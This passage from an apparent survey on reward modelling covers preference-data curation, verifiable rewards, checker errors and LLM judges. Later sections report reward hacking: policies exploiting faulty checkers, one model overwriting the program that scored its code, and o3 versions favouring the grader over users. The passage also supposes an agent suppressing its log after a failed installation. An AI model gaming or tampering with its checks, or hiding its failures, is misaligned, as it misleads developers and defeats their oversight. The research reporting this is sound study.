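High agreement does not rule out a shared bias. The reward model that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained on their filtered pairs ranked first on RewardBench in October 2024, with a score of 94.1%. But on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, it picked the correct answer only 48.0% of the time.

HelpSteer3 reduced this problem unevenly. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on its English pairs and another on its multilingual pairs, then tested both on RM-Bench. The table shows how often each model scored a concise correct answer above a wrong one.

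| Style of the wrong answer | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Detailed | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Detailed and formatted | 54.9% | 76.7% |

The two models detect errors equally well when style is equal, but length misleads the English model much more easily. The same filtering rules produced both sets of pairs, but the sets differ in language, prompt source and the company that supplied the annotators. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

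Guidelines can add a bias of their own. Annotators of the code pairs were told to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed a standard style. A reward model trained only on those pairs scored 94.0% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where the correct answer also looks better, and 52.2% on the hard ones. Wang and colleagues defend the guideline because readable code matters in real work. But a developer who wants correct programs would get misleading scores from a reward model trained on this carefully made data.

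The choice of annotation company may also affect the preferences collected. The company that supplied the English annotators returned mostly clear preferences, while the one that supplied the multilingual annotators returned mostly slight ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may train its annotators to judge more firmly, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality. The difference matters because their training loss gives more weight to stronger preferences.

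### Skywork-Reward-V2

The most ambitious attempt at curation relies on relabelling. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. The first of the two curation stages repeats the following steps eight times and covers about a million pairs.

1. Language models describe each pair. They record the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, which qualities the user probably wants, and a guideline for judging that pair.
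2. Annotators check a small share of the pairs against this description. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision. The results are the "gold" labels.
3. The researchers train a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled, called "silver", and test it on the gold pairs.
4. They search the unchecked pairs for ones that resemble the reward model's failures. If the model gives the correct choice a probability $p$, they fetch up to 8 similar pairs when $p \le 0.5$, and $\lceil 8(1-p) \rceil$ otherwise. A confident success at $p = 0.9$ leads to one new pair and a shaky one at $p = 0.6$ leads to four.
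5. Several language models label the new pairs by vote, with similar gold examples in the prompt.

The second stage uses no annotators. The researchers train another reward model on the gold labels alone. They keep a pair if the original label agrees with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models. A later, experimental version also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

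To check the second stage, people judged samples of the kept and reversed pairs. They agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals. When two of the company's older reward models did the filtering together, they agreed with 71% and 60%. The new filter is clearly better, but people still disagreed with about one in seven of the labels it kept.

### Which steps helped

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the process on an early version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the seed model, which they trained on a small starting set. The next table shows average accuracy across reward model benchmarks for the smaller first stage.

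| Training data | Seed | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

When people had guided the process, reversed pairs added 4 points at the end. Without human guidance they added 0.3, presumably because the models were worse at recognising wrong labels.

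A separate test of the first round measured how much the annotators contributed. Filtering by language models alone raised the seed score of 71.0 by 0.1 points. Human labelling added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when they also saw the description of the pair, and 3.2 when they followed the full protocol with search engines and language models. The three conditions used different subsets of the data, and reward models trained on those subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the test began, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, though the gain of 3.2 is unlikely to be.

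This result supports the defenders' claim that human judgment can improve a reward model a good deal. It also supports the critics, because most of the improvement depended on extra information and tools. Annotators who saw only the pair being compared, as in much ordinary preference data, contributed almost no measurable improvement.

Language models helped less with subjective pairs than with objective ones. When annotators relabelled gold pairs without language models, they matched the gold label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models guided by human labels matched 87% and 77%, and adding similar gold examples raised these figures to 93% and 84%. The comparison favours methods that use language models, because annotators had used them to make the gold labels.

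### What benchmark scores leave unproved

The reward models trained on curated comparisons did far better on RM-Bench than the company's previous ones. The drop in accuracy from normal comparisons to hard ones shows how much style skews each model's scores.

| Reward model | Normal | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older data, Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 71.9% | 42.1% | 29.8 |
| Older data, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 74.2% | 49.3% | 24.9 |
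| Curated data, Qwen3 (8 billion) | 85.7% | 70.1% | 15.6 |
| Curated data, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 95.0% | 86.5% | 8.5 |

The two Llama models are the fairest to compare because they start from the same network. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 49.3% to 86.5% with the curated data. The Qwen3 model trained on the same data made more than twice as many errors on the hard comparisons as the Llama model did, so careful curation does not guarantee that a reward model will resist the influence of style.

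A model can also score well because its training data included test examples. Liu and colleagues removed every training example that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and answers for runs as short as five, had a language model review the matches, and found no real overlap. These checks rule out most direct copying, but not paraphrased questions or training pairs built by the same method as the test pairs.

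Accuracy on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results elsewhere. Two models scored 94.4 and 80.9 on RewardBench but averaged 65.0 and 64.9 over seven benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or used very similar training data, so the ranking partly reflected small differences between similar models.

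In a more direct test, described in the paper's appendix, the researchers trained two policies against different reward models. Each score below is an average over four benchmarks of chat quality.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Then older 8B reward model | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Then older 27B reward model | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Then curated 8B reward model | 40.9 | 52.3 |
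| Original developer's chat version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The older 8B reward model made the Llama policy worse, while the curated one improved it by 7.7 points. This is good evidence that curation improves the finished policy, which is what matters. However, benchmarks of this kind use language models as judges, and these may favour the same responses as the language models that labelled the training data. The prompts also came from the researchers' own pool of preference pairs, which may have favoured the curated reward models.

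HelpSteer3 gives a reason for caution, because the reward model that resisted style best produced the smallest gain when used to train a policy. Wang and colleagues trained a policy against each of their reward models and tested it on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with a language model as judge. The starting policy scored 62.4. The multilingual reward model, which scored 80.0% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, raised this to 69.8. The English one, with 71.1%, raised it to 87.0, and the earlier HelpSteer2 model, with 48.0%, raised it to 80.7. Each policy trained on different prompts, which may account for some of the difference. The judge may also have rewarded style, in which case Arena Hard would be the misleading test.

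### Does more data help with matters of taste?

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how reward models scale when the comparisons are not carefully curated (*WorldPM*). They took about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted the choices in 12 test sets.

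On adversarial tests, which contain planted errors or fluent but irrelevant answers, prediction improved steadily with more data at every model size. On the six objective tests, such as mathematics and code, the smallest model improved on none, the 7-billion-parameter model improved weakly on two, and the largest improved on all six. On subjective tests, more data stopped helping early or made prediction worse, even for the largest model.

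The researchers suggest that style explains part of the result. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, while many of the people and models that labelled the subjective tests still favoured both. Adjusting for style changed the results on LMArena votes and GPT-4 labels but made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose expert labels seem less affected by style. Even so, more training data did not improve prediction on HelpSteer2 either. Wang and colleagues leave open why. One possible reason is that no single ranking fits people whose tastes differ.

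WorldPM's results may be compatible with the finding that 12 million uncurated pairs were useless, though they seem to contradict it. The Skywork test used an 8-billion-parameter model and averaged scores over mixed benchmarks, and WorldPM's 7-billion-parameter model also improved on few objective tests. The sources differ too, since most of Skywork's pool contains text written by language models, whereas StackExchange users vote on answers in fields they often know well. Choosing a good source is itself a crude form of curation, and in a trial with 800,000 pairs from each site, StackExchange votes produced a RewardBench score of 84.4, against 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora.

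Training first on a large uncurated dataset can also improve a reward model that is then trained on a small curated one. A 72-billion-parameter reward model trained only on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs scored 60.8% on RM-Bench's code questions and predicted 64.8% of LMArena votes. Training it on StackExchange votes first raised these figures to 69.3% and 66.7%. The gain was again larger on the code questions, where answers can be right or wrong.

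Skywork's results suggest that curation may improve predictions of subjective choices more than volume does. Its older Llama model predicted 62.2% of LMArena votes in one test, and the one trained on curated data predicted 77.3%. A model that Liu and colleagues trained on 100,000 public votes from the same site reached 69.4%. If the curated data included such votes, familiarity with the site's users could explain part of the gain.

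### An audit of five open datasets

Djuhera and colleagues used an independent reward model to check five popular datasets, including UltraFeedback and a HelpSteer dataset. In four of them, the model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The exception was a code dataset, where errors are easier to spot. Many HelpSteer pairs contained nearly identical answers, so there is little to learn from which one the annotators preferred.

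The reward model also makes mistakes, so its disagreement with 20–30% of the labels does not show that 20–30% of them are wrong. Its accuracy on RewardBench is 84.7%. If it were equally accurate on these datasets, and its errors were independent of errors in the labels, agreement of 70–80% would imply that between 7% and 21% of the labels are wrong. If its accuracy were instead 70.5%, as it is on RM-Bench, it would agree with only 70.5% of the labels even if all of them were correct. No person checked the disputed pairs, so the audit does not show whether the label or the reward model was correct in each case.

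The researchers then combined the best pairs from all five datasets. They first kept only pairs with well-written prompts and labels that matched the reward model's ranking. A Llama model trained on these 170,000 pairs averaged 54.2 across 14 benchmarks, barely above the 54.0 it scored with the best original dataset. The filters had removed too many ordinary requests for information and reasoning problems. After the researchers added about 20,000 pairs to restore the balance, including some with mediocre prompts, the average rose to 56.0. The final mixture was still 30% smaller than the best original dataset.

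### Each objection in turn

| Objection | What curation can do | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Extra judgments and fact checks remove many slips | Nobody knows how many wrong labels remain |
| Inconsistency | A specific guideline makes the question less vague | Agreement between people does not show that one person would repeat a choice |
| Real disagreement | Filtering removes contested pairs | People still disagree, and the score hides it |
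| Shared bias | Fact checks and instructions can weaken known biases | Unknown biases survive, and guidelines can add new ones |
| Hidden failures | Search and running code expose some errors | Annotators cannot check evidence they never receive |
| Overoptimisation | A more accurate score may postpone the decline | The policy can still find answers that the score overrates |

Curation best answers the objection about random error, but its effect on inconsistency is harder to judge. Skywork's annotators judged each pair against a description of what a good answer should contain, which left them less room to construct a preference on the spot. This also changed what the label means, from which answer the annotator liked to whether an answer meets a standard that a language model drafted.

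Skywork's protocol mostly avoids pairs on which people really disagree. Annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they could not decide. Liu and colleagues avoided conflicting preferences because, in early experiments they describe as under-studied, reward models trained on such preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as text format. Leaving out contested pairs may therefore help a reward model learn substance, but the researchers accept that their method may not capture minority preferences.

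Hidden failures limit curation more firmly. An annotator can run a program to catch a bug that a reader would miss, or search the web to catch an invented citation, but neither check would reveal that an agent suppressed its log after a failed installation. In such cases, annotators need more complete records, which filtering cannot supply.

The evidence on overoptimisation is encouraging but limited. Liu and colleagues used their reward models for best-of-n sampling on questions with known answers, where a fall in quality would be visible. Accuracy kept rising with n for all eight models on all five tasks, except for one small model on one set of science questions. But the benchmark provides only 32 answers per question, which limits the KL divergence to about 2.5, while Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 samples. The reinforcement learning results include only final scores, so they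 don't show whether quality had already begun to fall. The training pairs also came from existing public datasets, so the reward models were never trained on fresh comparisons of the policy's own answers.

### Cost, and annotators who rely on AI

Careful human judgment is slow, though not always expensive. Skywork used fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors. Each pair took them between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels at a total cost of between $8,000 and $80,000. HelpSteer2 used 3.4 annotators per answer on average and deliberately discarded about half of the annotations, so each one it kept cost about twice as much as a single judgment.

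Skywork kept its costs down partly by letting annotators use AI, which HelpSteer3 prohibited. For objective pairs, a language model often judged each answer correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it. The annotator still read the answers and made the final decision. Liu and colleagues argue that language models with search tools are more reliable than non-experts on mathematics, code and specialist facts, and the 3.2-point gain supports their claim. But a busy annotator may accept a plausible verdict without checking it, and the model's mistakes would then end up in the gold labels. The researchers saw strong biases in the labels of individual language models, yet used several of the same models to describe the pairs, assist the annotators and produce the silver labels.

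People also fully verified only a small part of the final dataset, fewer than 500,000 of its 26 million pairs (under 2%). The first stage included every pair that people had originally labelled, and it covered only about a million pairs. Language models or automatic rules labelled the other 25 million, and people checked only small samples of them. Skywork-Reward-V2 is therefore strong evidence that a modest number of careful human judgments can guide automatic labelling, but much weaker evidence about how good a reward model would be if people had made all the comparisons.

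## Can verifiable outcomes replace learned preferences?

Some tasks have outcomes that can be checked without consulting anyone's preferences, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks in place of the reward model.

### Rewarding answers that pass a check

Developers start with questions whose answers they know, or with programming tasks that come with tests. Training then repeats four steps.

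1. The policy writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. A program extracts the final result of each answer and compares it with the reference answer, or runs the code against the tests.
3. Each answer that passes earns a reward of 1, and each of the others earns 0.
4. The training algorithm makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely.

For the last step, developers often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the rest of its group. The advantage of answer $i$ is

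$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's own reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its advantage, and a cap limits how much a single update can change the policy. Developers can also add a KL penalty.

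If only 1 of the 8 answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65, so training reinforces a rare correct answer more strongly than a common one. If all 8 are correct or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. RLVR therefore needs questions that the policy answers correctly only some of the time.

### What a correct check removes

Most objections to preference comparisons no longer apply when a program checks answers correctly. The program gives the same result every time it checks the same answer. The answer to a sum does not depend on people's tastes, so there is no disagreement to average away. A checker that scores only the final result does not reward length or a confident tone. A reward of 1 also means the same thing on every question, whereas scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero point.

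Overoptimisation of a learned score disappears too, because there is no learned score. If a policy solves a problem 2% of the time, a sample of 100 answers contains a correct one 87% of the time, and an exact checker will find it. Sampling more answers raises that chance, but with a reward model it also raises the chance of finding an answer that the reward model badly overrates.

People still write the reference answers and the tests, and they decide that a correct final result is the goal. A mistake in either step can make the reward wrong.

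### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). It kept the usual RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half requests with constraints that a program could check.

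The developers applied RLVR as the last stage of training, after tuning the models on preference comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%, but the average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward gave worse results than using the verifiable reward alone. Weakening the KL penalty usually lowered the average across benchmarks, so a policy can still become too specialised even when the reward is accurate.

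*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports much larger gains from much longer training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a model that had only learned to predict text. It rewarded the model for correct results in mathematics, code and logic, and for presenting its reasoning in a required format. Over 10,400 updates, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

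DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", meaning that policies learn to exploit the reward models' errors. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated training.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which a reward for correct answers doesn't prevent. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. It also used reward models for general requests, where it had no correct answers to check against. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, but an earlier DeepSeek model, not people, had judged them. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage, because longer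 use could lead to reward hacking.

Developers still combine verifiable rewards with learned ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) says that production systems often use verifiable rewards for reasoning and a reward model for open conversation. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVR as the method of choice for training reasoning, citing 2026 technical reports from Microsoft, DeepSeek and the makers of Kimi. It also cites reports from Microsoft and Xiaomi on rewarding qualities such as style, consistency or length as well as correctness.

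### When the checker is wrong

A checker can reject a right answer, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. If it rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right answers and accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong ones, right answers earn $1-\rho^-$ on average and wrong ones earn $\rho^+$. The gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^- - \rho^+.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so learning depends on the gap between the rates at which the checker accepts right and wrong answers. A checker that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones has a gap of 0.7. If the gap is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if it is negative, the reward favours wrong answers.

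Flipping verdicts at random with probability $\varepsilon$ gives a gap of $1-2\varepsilon$, the same factor as for flipped preference labels. But a pass-or-fail reward has only one gap to shrink, so random flips don't distort it unevenly, as they do preference scores. Right answers still receive a higher reward on average as long as $J$ is positive.

For *Rate or Fate?* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping the test results at random. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), the model learned more slowly when $J$ was positive, learned nothing when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. The type of error also mattered. At $J = 0.3$, the model solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without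 errors.

Real checkers make many mistakes, and different kinds tend to err in different directions. A rule that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found 38.5% of about 226,000 answers rejected by a checker were correct. In one test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.90. An LLM that judged the same kind of answer rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.50.

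Wrong answers pass software tests more often. In 28.5% of sampled software repair tasks, an automated attacker found a fix that passed all the tests but was known to be wrong.

### Spurious rewards and wrong answer keys

Studies of faulty rewards have reached apparently opposite conclusions. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

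Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from random rewards or got worse. The Qwen model may have gained more because it had already trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers think that the cap on each update strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in code, or that strong models can improve from random rewards without having trained on the test. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Whatever the mechanism, a rising score on an old benchmark does not show that the reward contained useful information.

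Shao and colleagues also trained the model on incorrect reference answers and got within 5 points of the result with correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of those "incorrect" answers were right. Shao and colleagues had collected model answers that did not match the answer key, but some problems had several valid answers, and the matching program missed some equivalent forms. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data for these reasons.

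Training on the remaining wrong answers gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct ones, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. This was no better than rewarding every answer that put its result in a box, right or wrong. The loss in accuracy grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

These results undermine the claim that training on wrong answers works almost as well as training on right ones. They do not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Even the model trained entirely on wrong answers outperformed its starting version with one attempt per problem, though it did worse with several.

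Zhu and Kang found similar harm from ordinary human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). Five models were each 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. Replacing preference comparisons with an answer key removes one source of label noise, but developers still have to check the key for errors.

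### Why cheap graders can still work

The title *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* seems to contradict these findings. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. LLM graders decided whether each answer met a list of criteria, and three stronger LLMs scored the finished models.

The graders that agreed most with the stronger LLMs did not always produce the best models. Models trained with the open Gemma 4 26B as the grader in every test scored an average of only 1 point (on a 100-point scale) below those trained with the best grader for each test. They achieved 95% of the available improvement, at an estimated grading cost 98.8% below that of the stronger LLMs. The cheapest suitable grader averaged 2.7 points below the best, but it achieved only 46% of the improvement on one mixed set of medical questions. Some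 graders made models worse, and training the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a weak grader left it well below its starting score.

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Zhu and Kang | Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mathematics and database queries | Medical, legal and financial questions |
| Source of error | Wrong reference answers | LLM graders that misjudge criteria |
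| Point of comparison | Training on corrected answers | Training with the best grader tested |
| Measure of success | Matches with checked answers | Scores from three stronger LLMs |

The grader study had no error-free grader for comparison, so it cannot show how much grading errors hurt the models' performance. Even the best grader it tested may have limited them. The study does show that, for these tasks, a developer can often save a great deal of money by using a cheaper grader and get results not much worse than with an expensive one. Its judges may also share biases with the graders.

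The errors also differ. An incorrect reference answer is wrong every time the policy sees the question. Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model tended to give, so the right answer earned 0 and the model's usual mistake earned 1. Average reward during training was 149% higher with these wrong reference answers than with correct ones, because the model often made those mistakes already. By contrast, a grader that checks about 12 criteria per answer can misjudge one and still rank most answers correctly.

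Errors that change from one pass to the next do less damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers, redrawing these reversals each time the model saw a problem. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average validation score was within 1 point of error-free training. It was 2.0 points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%. There were only 90 validation problems, so the true loss at 20% could plausibly be as large as 2.9 points.

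Reversing individual answers did more harm than reversing whole groups at the same rate. At 10%, the best validation score was 0.864 with individual answers reversed and 0.891 with whole groups reversed, compared with 0.900 without errors. The group formula may explain why. If all 8 answers to a question are wrong, reversing the whole group gives them all the same reward, so nothing changes. Reversing a single answer gives that wrong answer an advantage of +2.65. With a 10% chance of reversal per answer, at least one wrong answer would gain an advantage in 57% of such groups.

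### Errors that a policy can exploit

A policy can easily earn reward by exploiting a predictable false positive, whereas random errors give it no pattern to learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted faults in a checker for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word but mostly kept its correct working. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "python", the policy learned to write imitation code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

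Predictable false negatives did less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the policy stopped using the mark and its performance nearly caught up with that of normal training. False negatives discourage a particular way of writing a correct answer, whereas false positives can reward wrong answers.

Training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. The outcome depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger and how much more reward it earned by doing so. As with the reward model that overrated one answer in 1,000, the average error rate is a poor guide to what strong optimisation will find.

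### Does training on checkable tasks improve conversation?

If training on mathematics also made a model a better conversational assistant, developers might need no preference data for conversation. Comparisons between RLVR and RLHF usually cannot show whether it does, because the methods differ in both prompts and rewards. Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and rewards separately.

They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from a checker or from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which its developers had trained on curated comparisons. The table shows some of the results. HumanEval tests programming, and the last two columns show how often an LLM judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's.

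| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Academic subjects, checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Academic subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
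| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics with checker, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers improved conversation a good deal, but much less than training on chat requests with a reward model did. The prompts mattered as well as the reward, since switching from the checker to the reward model on mathematics prompts barely changed the conversation scores, presumably because answers to such prompts leave little room for better conversation.

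Transfer in the other direction was stronger. The model trained on chat requests nearly matched the checker-trained model on MATH-500 and HumanEval, even though its answers were never checked against a reference during training. It did worse on the harder AIME problems, but when Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the chat-trained version did better on them.

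The conversation scores come from an LLM, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model. The chat-trained model stayed well ahead under a different LLM judge, though that judge gave lower scores, and after Arena-Hard scores were adjusted for length and formatting.

These results do not show that a preference reward model can replace checks for reasoning in general. The reward model may have learned to recognise correct answers, since its annotators looked up facts and had code run. Each policy also received only 60 rounds of training, on answers of at most 3,072 tokens, whereas R1-Zero received 10,400 updates on answers ten or twenty times as long. On mathematics, 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the gain from 5,000, so the training may mainly have brought out abilities the model already had. DeepSeek was concerned about much longer training, which gives a policy more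 opportunity to exploit a reward model.

The half-and-half mixture kept the gains in mathematics and added much of the improvement in conversation. Training first on mathematics with the checker and then on chat with the reward model gave 83.2 on MATH-500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than any result in the table, though with twice as much training. Its AlpacaEval score was 48.8, well below the 61.2 from training on chat alone. These results support using verifiable rewards alongside learned preferences rather than in place of them.

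### Goals that a check leaves out

A program can check whether a letter of condolence stays under 200 words but not whether it is kind, so a policy can pass the check and still write badly. Tülu 3 reports overoptimisation on prompts with constraints of this sort. Written rubrics can cover more of what matters, but grading against them usually requires an LLM judge.

Even for technical tasks, a check often measures less than developers want. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic test in which models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether they labelled the examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

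Policies can also interfere with the check if they have access to it. In another experiment in the review, a small model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It learned to do so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

A policy may also learn to aim at whatever the grader rewards, even when the check is correct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents about what the grader rewarded and what users or OpenAI's leaders wanted. In the documents for some copies, the grader favoured one kind of behaviour and people favoured the opposite. For other copies, these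 preferences were swapped.

If a model follows its users or developers, changing its beliefs about the grader should not make it act against them. The o3 versions often followed the grader instead, and later versions did so more than earlier ones on several coding and honesty tasks, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The researchers tested intermediate versions, not the released model, and could not rule out that some feature of the invented documents favoured one side.

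A policy trained with a reward model can also learn to aim for high scores instead of what the developers want, so this problem is not specific to RLVR. A more accurate checker would not reveal it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a policy that aims for high scores gives the same answers and earns the same rewards as one that aims to do what the developers want.

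## Can an AI judge stand in for the human annotator?

A language model can judge answers that no program can check. Developers have trained models on such judgments since at least 2022, and they also use LLM judges to help clean human data. An LLM judge costs far less than a human annotator and does not tire. But it is trained on human writing, and often on human preferences too, so it may repeat the faults that critics find in human choices and introduce new ones.

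### Three ways to use a judge

The simplest method replaces only the annotator. The judge reads a prompt and two answers and picks one, and developers train an ordinary reward model on the picks. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, so developers can instead train the reward model on the probability that the judge would write "A" rather than "B".

In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset by having GPT-4 label pairs of answers. GPT-4 scored both answers in each pair for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then scored them again in the opposite order. The answer with the higher average became the preferred one. They showed GPT-4 both answers at once because, in early trials, judges that graded answers one at a time often gave similar answers identical scores.

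Developers can also drop the reward model and let the judge score the policy's answers directly during reinforcement learning. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF*, asked the judge for a score from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible scores by their probabilities:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x, y).$$

If the judge gives an answer a 20% chance of scoring 6, 50% of scoring 7 and 30% of scoring 8, the reward is the weighted average, 7.1. Two answers that would both get a 7 can therefore receive different rewards. The judge has to score every answer the policy writes, which takes more computation than running a small reward model, but developers do not have to retrain a reward model as the policy's answers change.

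In the third method, developers train the judge itself. A generative reward model writes an analysis of the answers before it gives a verdict. During training it writes several analyses of the same pair, and each gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the recorded choice and 0 if it doesn't. This is RLVR with the preference label treated as the correct answer. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the reward only if the judge chose correctly with the answers in both orders, so that favouring the first position would not be rewarded. Developers can also sample several analyses of a new pair and take a vote.

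An AI judge's written analysis gives people something to check, but its reward depends only on the verdict. A judge that picks the correct response because it is longer gets the same reward as one that finds the error in the other response. If the labels came from annotators, the judge is also rewarded for predicting their mistakes.

### Constitutional AI and the first comparison with human labels

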